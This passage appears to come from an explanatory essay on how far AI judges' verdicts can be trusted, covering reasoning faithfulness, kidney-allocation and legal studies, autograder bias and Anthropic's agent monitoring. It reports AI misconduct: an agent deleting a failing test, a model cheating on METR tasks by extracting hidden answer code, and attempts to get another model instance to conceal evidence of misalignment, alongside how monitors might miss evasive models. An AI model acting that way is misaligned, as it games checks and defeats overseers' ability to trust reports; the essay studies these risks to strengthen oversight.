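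The experiment shows that reasoning can leave out an important influence, but it does not rule out that the reasoning also affected the verdict. In the maths problem above, the judge probably needed the calculation to reach its verdict. In a quarrel or a dispute about cheating, the model can find a respectable argument for almost any verdict, so a rationalisation is easier to write and harder to detect.

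An evaluator can test a particular judge by stopping it partway through its reasoning about the deleted test, asking for an immediate verdict, and repeating this at different points. If the verdict after the first sentence nearly always matches the final one, the remaining reasoning isn't changing much. The evaluator can also edit the reasoning, for instance by inserting the claim that the user gave permission, and check whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the judge's reasoning may only justify a verdict it had already reached, or the judge may have noticed that the claim contradicts the record.

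### Being persuaded by someone else's reasoning

A judge may also read another model's reasoning. For example, records of coding agents often contain the agent's own account of why it acted. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether seeing this kind of reasoning helps. They had models answer factual and mathematical questions, then asked ten judges whether each answer was correct, with and without the reasoning behind it.

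The table covers 500 factual questions answered by the small model Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% right. The paper gives errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning | All verdicts correct, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
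| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 58% → 33% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 74% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 63% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 76% → 84% |

The reasoning persuaded the weak judge to accept most of the wrong answers. This might be partly because the reasoning came from another copy of the same model, but Llama3-8B's acceptance rate for wrong answers also rose, from 77% to 92%. Tu and colleagues point out that reasoning can remain coherent after an early mistake. In one example, the model placed a Green Day song on the wrong album and then built a plausible story about who appeared in the video.

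The stronger judges did better, but the last column makes them look better than they are. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would be right 76.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 only reached about that level, and Claude was the only one of the four to exceed it. Claude also began to reject almost half of the right answers, so reading the reasoning seems to have made it more likely to reject answers in general, as well as better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

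When most of the answers in a test are right, a judge can score well while accepting most of the wrong ones. On simple maths problems where 94% of the answers were right, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it then accepted 99% of all answers, including most of the wrong ones.

When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of the small model, all the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers. To find out why, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made it less fluent without making it false. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false statements had a stronger effect. The judges therefore responded to accuracy, as they should, but also to fluency.

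In the case of the deleted test, an agent's fluent explanation of why the test was wrong may lead a judge to accept a deletion it would have flagged from the actions alone. Hiding the explanation would also hide honest reports. An evaluator could instead get one verdict from the actions alone and a second from the full record, and send the case to a person when the two differ.

The experiment makes it plausible that a judge can be misled by its own fluent reasoning, but it doesn't test this. These judges received a finished argument, whereas a judge that writes its own reasoning can change direction partway through.

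### Good analysis without a single right verdict

When people disagree about the verdict, we can still assess the reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by experts. A criterion might require an answer to mention a particular person's interests or to weigh two duties against each other. Two answers can reach opposite verdicts and both score well, so this method suits contested cases better than a single "correct" label.

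Models scored lower on the benchmark than one might expect from systems that write such competent analyses. Zhu and Lazar replied that the scoring was partly responsible. A long list of criteria could have that effect. If a scenario had 23 equally weighted criteria, an answer that covered the 14 most important points and made no mistakes would get about 61%. A longer answer that mentioned everything would score higher, even if it made the decisive point hard to find. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models reason badly about dilemmas. The lay raters in *Discerning What Matters*, who compared whole analyses, also judged the models' reasons to be about as good as people's.

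But a good analysis doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. A model might summarize the case for and against the agent that deleted the test well enough that both sides would accept it, and then output "cheated" in six runs out of ten. The analysis would be useful to a person who had to decide, but the verdict would add very little to it.

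## What counts as a good verdict when informed people disagree?

A contested case has no agreed answer, so an evaluator has to choose a standard before scoring a verdict on it. Suppose 100 engineers read the record of an agent that deleted a faulty test and said so. Sixty call it cheating and forty don't. If an AI judge also calls it cheating, its score depends on whether the evaluator wants it to match most engineers, represent all of them, give a defensible answer, find the truth, or recognise that the question is open.

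### Matching the majority or the spread

The case for matching the majority is practical. It produces one answer, anyone can check it against a survey, and it disappoints the fewest people. The main objection is that it makes the minority disappear. If the judge answers "Yes" in a share *x* of its runs, the chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen engineer is

$$A(x)=0.6x+0.4(1-x)=0.4+0.2x$$

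Agreement keeps rising until *x* reaches 1, so a test that counts agreement rewards a judge for never giving the minority's answer.

| The judge's answers | Agreement with a random engineer | Error in representing the split |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 60% | 40 points |
| "Yes" in 60% of runs | 52% | 0 points |
| "Yes" in 50% of runs | 50% | 10 points |
| Always "No" | 40% | 60 points |

The judge that always answers "Yes" agrees with most people but misstates the distribution of their answers by 40 percentage points. That error matters if the model stands in for a population, such as survey respondents, and this is the best argument for reproducing the spread of answers. But if a judge reproduces the spread by varying its own answer, two agents with identical records could get opposite verdicts by chance. It could avoid that inconsistency by reporting that about 60% of engineers would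 call the behavior cheating, but that is a prediction about engineers, and somebody would still have to decide whether the agent cheated.

### Assuming that a right answer exists

Both of these standards define a good verdict in terms of people's opinions, but the sixty engineers could be wrong. People who argue about a contested case usually think it has a right answer, and past majorities have made serious mistakes. But if truth is the standard, nobody can check whether a verdict meets it.

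A majority can be strong evidence of the truth, but only under strong assumptions. If each engineer has the same chance *p* of being right, they err independently, and neither answer is more likely at the start, the odds that the sixty are right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{60-40}$$

If *p*, each engineer's chance of being right, is 55%, the odds are about 55 to 1 that the majority is right, but if *p* is 45%, they are about 55 to 1 that it is wrong. We have no track record for contested cases, so we don't know whether *p* is above or below 50%. The engineers have also probably learned from the same colleagues and textbooks, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

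### Who gets the kidney?

Organ allocation is contested, and researchers had already collected many people's choices about it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put the same choices to nine language models. They presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In each case, two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The models had to name a patient in a fixed format, so most of their answers were unreflective verdicts, though DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers.

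The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients described by age, daily drinks and number of dependents. The patients differed in one trait in nine pairs and in several traits in the other five. Each model went through the set 60 times. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients who had fewer of them, whereas most people preferred those with more.

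The models also varied much less than people did. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority's choice. For the eight models with reported figures, 0.2% to 6.2% of answers went against the model's own usual choice. These figures measure uniformity rather than agreement with people, so a model could score 0% by always choosing the patient most people would reject. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, departed from its usual choice in 4.4% of answers, more than DeepSeek-V3's 0.8% but still far below the human figure.

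In the second experiment, the researchers combined three traits to make eight patient profiles. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. In an earlier study, 289 people had judged all 28 pairs of profiles, and each model now judged every pair 30 times. A profile's win rate is the share of its pairings that it won. The table compares the win rates of two otherwise healthy patients, a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker. People ranked the young heavy drinker higher.

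| Model | Answers against the model's usual choice (first experiment) | Win rate of the young heavy drinker | Win rate of the old light drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% | 72% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 68% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not reported | 61% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 60% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% | 59% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% | 53% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 57% | 72% |
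| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% | 49% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 43% | 68% |

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that several models fixate on a single trait. They report that both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, and that Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash invariably chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and might pass over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. The win rates support the claim of fixation for the DeepSeek models, with a few exceptions. DeepSeek-R1's figures imply that younger patients won about 96% of the time across the 16 types of contest against older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's strong priority for light drinkers disappeared when the researchers raised or lowered the temperature, so "fixation" seems too strong a word for it.

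A third experiment used cases from a study of how stable people's moral preferences are. When one patient was better on every trait, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and the models did too. In cases chosen because they divide people, most models often favoured the patient whom the majority had rejected. For example, having child dependents often did not outweigh a criminal record in the models' choices. The models also gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain, while people gave more to time on the waiting list.

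The researchers then repeated the first experiment with a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it fairly evenly across the pairs, but the models hardly used it. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though much less than people did. Replacing the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" did little to increase indecision, although the wording had some effect on Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

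Training on people's choices helped with some of this. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. One of them, Qwen3-14B, predicted 58% of those people's other decisions before training and 77% afterward. The trained models also began to flip the coin when it was available, but over 60% of their flips were on cases where the person had made a choice. For comparison, if people flipped the coin a quarter of the time, a model that flipped at random would make the same mistake on 75% of its flips.

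Dickerson and colleagues argue that comparing one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people is appropriate when a single system advises everyone, even though one person asked 60 times would also be fairly uniform. A more serious limitation is that the participants were mostly from Western countries and had no specified medical training, so their disagreement may differ from that of informed people. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less decisive.

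### Is indecision a virtue when someone must choose?

The models rarely chose "I need more information," and this is the hardest part of their decisiveness to defend, because a profile with three traits omits facts that any transplant doctor would want, such as whether the kidney is compatible with each patient. Asking for such facts makes sense when they might settle the case, but in a contested case they can't, so a judge that keeps asking only postpones the decision.

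Flipping a coin settles the matter and gives both patients an equal chance. That seems fair if their claims are about equally strong, but it is harder to justify when the judge thinks one claim is probably stronger. A judge that correctly identifies the stronger claim 70% of the time would favor it only 50% of the time by flipping a coin.

People may also flip coins to avoid responsibility. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news report (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people express indecision "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". If he is right, a model that matched the human rate of coin flips would be copying a motive it shouldn't copy.

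The argument for a lottery is stronger when a model decides than when a doctor does. A doctor who always favours light drinkers affects a few patients, and another doctor may have the opposite habit. If a thousand hospitals used the same model, a heavy drinker could lose in all of them. Randomising close calls would prevent this, but only if the model could tell which calls were close.

An AI system that declines to give any verdict leaves the choice to somebody else. This is useful if that person knows more or has the authority to decide, but if two patients need the same donated kidney and nobody allocates it, neither patient benefits.

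### Reasonable verdicts instead of correct ones

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues argue that evaluators should mostly give up looking for correct moral verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' ethical competence. All but one evaluated the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 28 checked consistency, 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None investigated whether a model's justification was actually the basis of its verdict.

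Snoswell and colleagues start from John Rawls's view that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. To get a single reference answer from people who disagree, an evaluator has to combine their judgments. Different methods give different results, and Snoswell and colleagues see no way to choose among them. The combined judgments can also be inconsistent even when each person's are not. Suppose three engineers agree that an agent cheats if and only if it both acts without permission and misleads the user. One thinks the agent did both, another thinks it only acted without permission, and the third thinks it only misled the user. A majority vote on each question would find that the agent did both but did not cheat.

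| | Acted without permission? | Misled the user? | Cheated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but a judge that matched the majority on all three questions would contradict the definition they share.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead hold a model to the standards that people in a pluralistic society expect of one another. It should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. They think such a model would support cooperation, because people could predict how it would respond to different reasons even if they disagreed with its verdicts. They also want users and communities to be able to steer it towards their own values within reasonable limits.

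An unreflective verdict can only partly meet this standard. An evaluator can check whether a bare "Yes" is within the acceptable range and whether the judge answers similar cases the same way, but the verdict contains no reasons to assess. The model may still be able to argue well when asked. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, with better elicitation, even some smaller models did well on the four abilities it identifies in moral reasoning.

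### What can this standard still call an error?

The standard still rules out many verdicts. A judge would fail if it concluded from a spelling mistake in the agent's explanation that the agent had cheated, if it cited a warning that isn't in the record, or if it condemned one agent and cleared another whose conduct was the same in every relevant way. An evaluator can identify each of these failures without knowing whether deleting the test was cheating.

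The acceptable-range standard is much less useful against a bias that stays within the range. Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 contested cases and always sides against the agent. Every verdict is defensible and the judge is perfectly consistent, but ruling this way would look prejudiced. A model that always gave the kidney to the younger patient could also pass, because many people accept age as a reason. To catch such a bias, the evaluator has to examine the pattern of verdicts and decide how much variation a reasonable judge would show. This requires some of the comparison with people that the standard was supposed to replace.

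Someone must also decide where the acceptable range ends. If it includes any verdict that at least 10% of informed people accept, popularity matters again, but with a lower threshold than a majority. That threshold would also have excluded some views that later generations came to accept, including the view that "all men are created equal" supports women's right to vote. The survey offers little help with setting the range. It counts ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, but later describes this part of the standard as "still untouched".

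### What happens when a court has to decide

Courts can't leave a contested case open for long, and one side has to lose. Published reasons, precedent and appeals help make this tolerable. An AI system that decided such cases would therefore need to do more than give an answer that some lawyers accept.

A good verdict should at least stay the same when somebody rephrases the question. Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each in 2,000 wordings, and the answers changed with the wording. With 2,000 wordings, the measured share of each answer is accurate to within about two percentage points, provided the wordings are a fair sample. The results show that a litigant could win or lose because of how somebody phrased the question. They don't show that any particular answer was indefensible, and five questions are too few to establish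 how common the problem is across the law.

Some judges and scholars have proposed a more modest use, having a model report what ordinary readers take a legal term to mean. This is the standard of matching the majority, which appeals because ordinary usage is a matter of fact. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this use with questions that had two possible answers. Models were inconsistent across variants of the same question, and their answers correlated at best moderately with people's. The correlation was strongest for larger models with further training to follow instructions, so pretraining on a huge amount of text was not enough.

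Other critics object to more than models' accuracy. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute the claim that a model's output can serve as empirical evidence of a law's meaning and so reduce the role of judges' own choices. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. An earlier summary, The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), describes the experimental results as "brittle and arbitrary" and adds that the usual justifications for using models don't work for judging. Better models might produce less brittle results, but that wouldn't necessarily justify using them for judging.

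In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students in the original experiment had responded the same way, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

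Whether GPT-4o did well depends on the standard. If a good verdict is one that experienced judges would give, GPT-4o did badly. If the right answer follows from precedent alone, it did better than the judges. If both approaches are reasonable, the experiment doesn't show that either GPT-4o or the judges made an error. A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the result reveals either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". The judges' results are also imprecise, because only about eight judges read each version if each judge read one.

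Some legal failures don't depend on how we treat disagreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. The human examiners found "cardinal errors" and said of one answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A judgment like that fails the standard of arguing well, even if a reasonable court could reach the same verdict.

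Courts also care about who decides. In February 2026, a US appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI in his work on a case. In a passage reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The court was also concerned about a public perception that federal judges outsource their work. On this view, a good verdict from a model isn't enough, because the parties are entitled to a human judge's decision.

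### How unanimous models can hide human disagreement

Several models can agree on a case that divides informed people, so their agreement doesn't show that the case is easy. In the example with the engineers, five people chosen at random would all give the same answer only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09). But if five models have each learned which answer is more popular and give it 98% of the time, they would be unanimous in about 90% of trials (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), even though the engineers are just as divided.

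A low temperature can make a model repeat its most likely answer, but the kidney experiments used temperature 1. The models' probabilities must therefore already have been skewed toward one answer.

In one of the kidney pairs, a 55-year-old who had two dependents and two drinks a day competed with an 18-year-old who had no dependents and didn't drink. Eight of the nine models chose the 18-year-old in at least 93% of their runs. Someone who consulted only those eight might conclude that dependents hardly matter here. The models can also disagree sharply, as they did about the young heavy drinker and the old light drinker, but their agreement in other cases doesn't show whether people agree.

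*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a single answer can hide a legal dispute, such as whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle under a park's ban on vehicles. A model that answers "Yes" has chosen the literal reading over one based on the ban's purpose, but its answer looks like a fact about English. Readers then see neither the rival reading nor the need to argue for the choice. If several models gave the same answer, it would look even more like a fact.

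Dickerson and colleagues say systems should show several plausible recommendations and how often people would favour each. An evaluator could test this by asking a judge to estimate how 100 informed people would divide, then comparing the estimate with a real survey. A judge that always answers "Yes" in the engineers' case might still estimate the split at 60 to 40, but the evaluator would learn this only by asking.

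## How far should evaluators and overseers rely on such verdicts?

Developers already act on more AI verdicts than any human staff could check. AI judges grade evaluations, supply rewards during training and review what agents do, often before a person has seen the case. An overseer has to decide which verdicts to accept, which to send to a person, and how much to trust an overall score calculated from them.

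### Where AI verdicts already carry weight

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the name "autograders" for AI judges that mark evaluations. It notes that some studies have found systematic biases in them, such as higher marks for models of the grader's own family, for longer answers, and for certain styles or keywords. Evaluators therefore need to test an autograder on the specific task before they trust it. AISI proposes doing this and the evaluation together, with a statistical model that estimates each influence on the marks. A simplified version is

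$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{1-P(\text{pass})}=q_{\text{model}}+s_{\text{grader}}+f\,(\text{same family})+\ell\,(\text{length})$$

where *q* is the quality of the model under test, *s* is the grader's leniency, and *f* and *ℓ* are the extra credit for family and length. If *f* is 0.4, an answer with a 50% chance of passing has a 60% chance when the grader belongs to the same family. With several graders marking the same answers, the analysis can tell a good model from a lenient grader. But if every grader overrates the same answers, the result looks exactly like quality, and only marks from people or known answers can expose it.

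Grading errors matter more as models improve. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) examines this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level maths problems on which the best models score about 85%. The remaining 15% includes real mistakes, faulty problems and judging errors. If a judge rejected 5% of right answers and made no other errors, a model that got 850 of 1,000 problems right would have about 43 right answers rejected along with its 150 wrong ones, so 22% of its apparent mistakes would be the judge's. A better model that got 980 right would have 49 right answers rejected along with its 20 wrong ones, and the judge's errors would make up 71% of the apparent mistakes.

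Using verdicts as rewards is riskier than using them as grades, because training makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including answers it rewards by mistake. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a phrase that gets top marks regardless of quality. Someone grading one answer per question would rarely notice. But if a developer samples 100 answers to each question and trains the model on the highest-scoring one, the samples will include at least one such answer for about 63% of questions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A judge that is good enough for grading can therefore be too weak for training, and developers need to keep testing it as the trained model changes.

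Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how large the third use has become. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, which leaves little time for written reasoning. That month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

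Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagging rate at one or two transcripts per thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one or two million of them. None of these figures measures how much misconduct the monitors miss. A low rate of blocked actions could result from well-behaved agents or from a monitor that seldom detects anything.

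Reading transcripts at random is a slow way to find out. Even if a reviewer reads 3,000 transcripts and finds no misconduct, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, or at least 50,000 transcripts a week at this scale. Planting known cases of misconduct and counting how many the monitor catches takes far less work. Lazar suggests a similar test with real agent logs in which evaluators know that something morally relevant happened. People, helped by AI agents, would identify what mattered in each log, and the evaluators would then check whether a monitor working alone could find it.

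### Two measurements that depend on a classification

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the share at AL4 at 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

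A modest error rate could badly distort the 26% figure. If Claude led 15% of the work, and the rater recognised 90% of that but also labelled 15% of everything else as "led", the index would be 26% (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26). Such errors are less likely to explain the rise since February. A rater that mislabelled 15% of other work would have reported about 15% that month even if Claude had led nothing, but the reported figure was under 1%. So if the same rater judged both months in the same way, it made very few such errors in February.

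It might still have made more of them in August. As Claude takes on more of each task, more of the work falls near the line between AL3 and AL4. The verdict there depends on what counts as "close" direction, which informed people could disagree about. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a few hundred of the same records without seeing the models' ratings.

Outsiders find it hard to do such checks in public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who will monitor metrics like the index and have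 access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

In the other case, an estimate depended even more on how evaluators classified the model's behavior. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

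| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, partly because so few of the tasks are long. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If a model passed four of those five, three of them by cheating, its success rate on those tasks would be 80% if METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, 20% if it counted them as failures, and 50% if it discarded them.

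METR doesn't specify in its post whether people, a model or both decided which runs were cheating, so the spread among its three estimates isn't evidence about AI judges. But it shows how much an estimate can depend on yes-or-no verdicts about conduct, whoever gives them. METR published all three estimates and treated none as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. An evaluator who uses an AI judge to detect cheating should do the same, and report how the result changes if the doubtful verdicts are reversed.

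METR also found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was overt enough for OpenAI to catch. It would worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. An overseer whose monitor starts flagging fewer cases therefore can't assume conduct has improved and should plant new known cases to check.

### Automating most verdicts and keeping people on the hard ones

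Lazar argues that developers can't avoid automating moral judgment. Capable agents will face far more kinds of situations than anyone can list, so any set of written rules will be incomplete and ambiguous, and someone or something has to interpret it. People can't do all the interpreting without giving up the benefits that developers build agents for. Outside controls don't remove the need, in his view, because a filter or monitor must also judge which actions are acceptable. Developers could restrict agents until simple rules were enough, but he thinks this would lose a lot of value and get harder as agents improve.

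He is clearly right about the volume. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions a month would keep more than 17,000 people busy full time. Machines must therefore give most of the verdicts, but this doesn't show that those verdicts have to be unreflective or that people must accept every one. Some restrictions are also easy to enforce. If a company tells agents never to delete a test without asking, the monitor only has to check whether the agent asked, not whether the deletion was cheating.

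Lazar himself calls cases unlike the training data the "Achilles heel" of machine learning, which is a good reason to keep people judging novel cases. People make mistakes too, but an engineer can read the requirements or ask the user what they allowed, and is less likely than another language model to repeat the AI judge's error. Contested cases also need people, even though a person may be no closer to a correct answer, because somebody has to take responsibility for the choice and hear an appeal.

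Anthropic also recommends caution in strange cases in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. It relies mostly on judgment instead of strict rules, partly because rules can't anticipate every situation. It asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility suited to open empirical ones, and to adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other, much as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. An intuition therefore counts as evidence but can be wrong.

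Under the constitution, Claude should keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour in unusual situations. If its reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. It should also be especially careful before deciding that a safeguard doesn't apply, and should report that it can't finish a task rather than bypass one. An agent that followed this advice would leave the failing test in place and tell the user why the test looked faulty.

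This is sensible guidance for an agent, but it gives an overseer no new reason to trust Claude's intuitions. If Anthropic trains Claude with the constitution and Claude's quick verdicts then agree with it, the agreement is evidence that the training worked. It can't also be independent evidence that the constitution is right, which is the same problem Cummins saw in the intuitions of the philosophers he criticised.

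### What review of the hard cases can achieve

If a judge errs on 5% of 800 routine cases and 30% of 200 hard ones, it makes 40 errors on the routine cases and 60 on the hard ones. It is right 90% of the time overall, but the hard cases, a fifth of the total, contain three-fifths of its errors. The table shows what a company gets from 200 human reviews, depending on which cases it sends and how good the reviewers are.

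| Cases that people review | Reviewers' error rate | Errors left | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 90% |
| 200 at random | 0% | 80 | 92% |
| The 200 hard cases | 0% | 40 | 96% |
| The 200 hard cases | 10% | 60 | 94% |
| The 200 hard cases | 30% | 100 | 90% |

If people do no better than the judge on hard cases, having them review those cases gains nothing. Reviewers may also defer to a verdict they have already seen. If they would be right on their own but leave half of the judge's errors uncorrected, 70 errors remain instead of 40. Having reviewers record their own verdicts before they see the judge's is safer.

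The table also depends on the company knowing which cases are hard. The cheapest way to look for them is to ask the judge the same question several times and send the case to a person if the answers differ. This catches most errors when the judge's verdict varies between runs, but few when the judge is consistently wrong. If the judge gives the wrong verdict on a case 60% of the time, five runs will disagree about 91% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵). If it is wrong 98% of the time, they will disagree only about 10% of the time. If 40 of 100 errors were of the first kind and 60 of the second, the method would find about 42.

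Repeated sampling is likely to miss errors caused by a strong misleading cue, such as a famous story with one fact changed. It also misses contested cases on which the model hardly varies, as in the kidney experiments. Lazar asks whether a model's true answer is a single sample or the result on which many samples converge. An overseer may prefer the converged result because it is more stable, but it can still be wrong.

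Other checks don't depend on the judge's hesitation. An evaluator can rename a file or retell the record from another point of view and see whether the verdict changes. The company can send certain kinds of cases to people however sure the judge seems, such as those in which the agent claims an exception to a rule. It should also have people review a few of the cases that looked routine, since otherwise nobody will learn how many hard cases are being mistaken for routine ones.

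### What a panel of judges adds

Instead of asking one judge again, an evaluator can ask several judges and take the majority. If three judges each have a probability *p* of being right and err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. But if all three make exactly the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so paying for two extra verdicts adds no accuracy. A panel can even be less accurate than a single judge. On cases with a misleading cue, where each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is right 35% of the time.

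How much a unanimous verdict adds to a single judge's depends on how independent the judges' errors are. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time will all agree in 37% of cases, and when they agree they will be right about 93% of the time. If their errors are identical, they will always agree and still be right only 70% of the time. An overseer can't tell from the agreement alone which situation applies.

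The evidence suggests that AI models share many errors. As leading models have become more capable, their mistakes have become more similar, so choosing the three strongest judges may be a poor way to get independent opinions. The chatbots in the Waterloo study, for example, shared a preference for existing policies. Asking one model repeatedly barely helped the small Qwen judges, so it is no substitute for a panel.

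Using cases with known answers, an evaluator can measure how often two judges are wrong together. If each errs 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 9% of cases. If both are wrong on 25%, the second judge adds very little. A judge that reviews another copy of itself might also help it hide misconduct. The incidents that OpenAI described to METR included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. A judge from a different family, or one with access to different information, adds more to a panel than its accuracy alone would suggest.

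### Correcting an overall figure with a human audit

Often an evaluator needs a rate more than a set of individual verdicts, and a small human audit can then correct for a judge's leniency. Say that a judge marks 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People mark a random sample of 300 and pass 75%. The judge had passed 84% of the same 300, so it was nine percentage points more lenient than the auditors. Applying that difference to the full set gives

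$$80\%+(75\%-84\%)=71\%$$

The audit alone would have given 75%, but the judge's marks suggest the sample was a little easier to pass than the full set. Chance can easily produce a gap like this in a sample of 300.

How much the judge adds depends on how often it disagrees with the auditors on individual answers, and the nine-point difference doesn't reveal this. If the judge passes 9% of the answers that people fail and never does the reverse, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the audit alone. If it wrongly passes 14% and wrongly fails 5%, the net difference is still nine points, but the standard error is again about 2.5. In that case the 10,000 AI verdicts have added almost no precision to the 300 human ones. (The 9%, 14% and 5% are shares of all the answers in the sample.)

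The correction applies only to the total. The evaluator still doesn't know which of the 8,000 passes were mistakes, so the audit can't justify relying on any particular pass. The audit also measures only the judge's average performance. If 1% of the answers are novel in a way that matters, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, too few to measure how the judge does on novel cases. The evaluator should sample novel cases more heavily and report their results separately.

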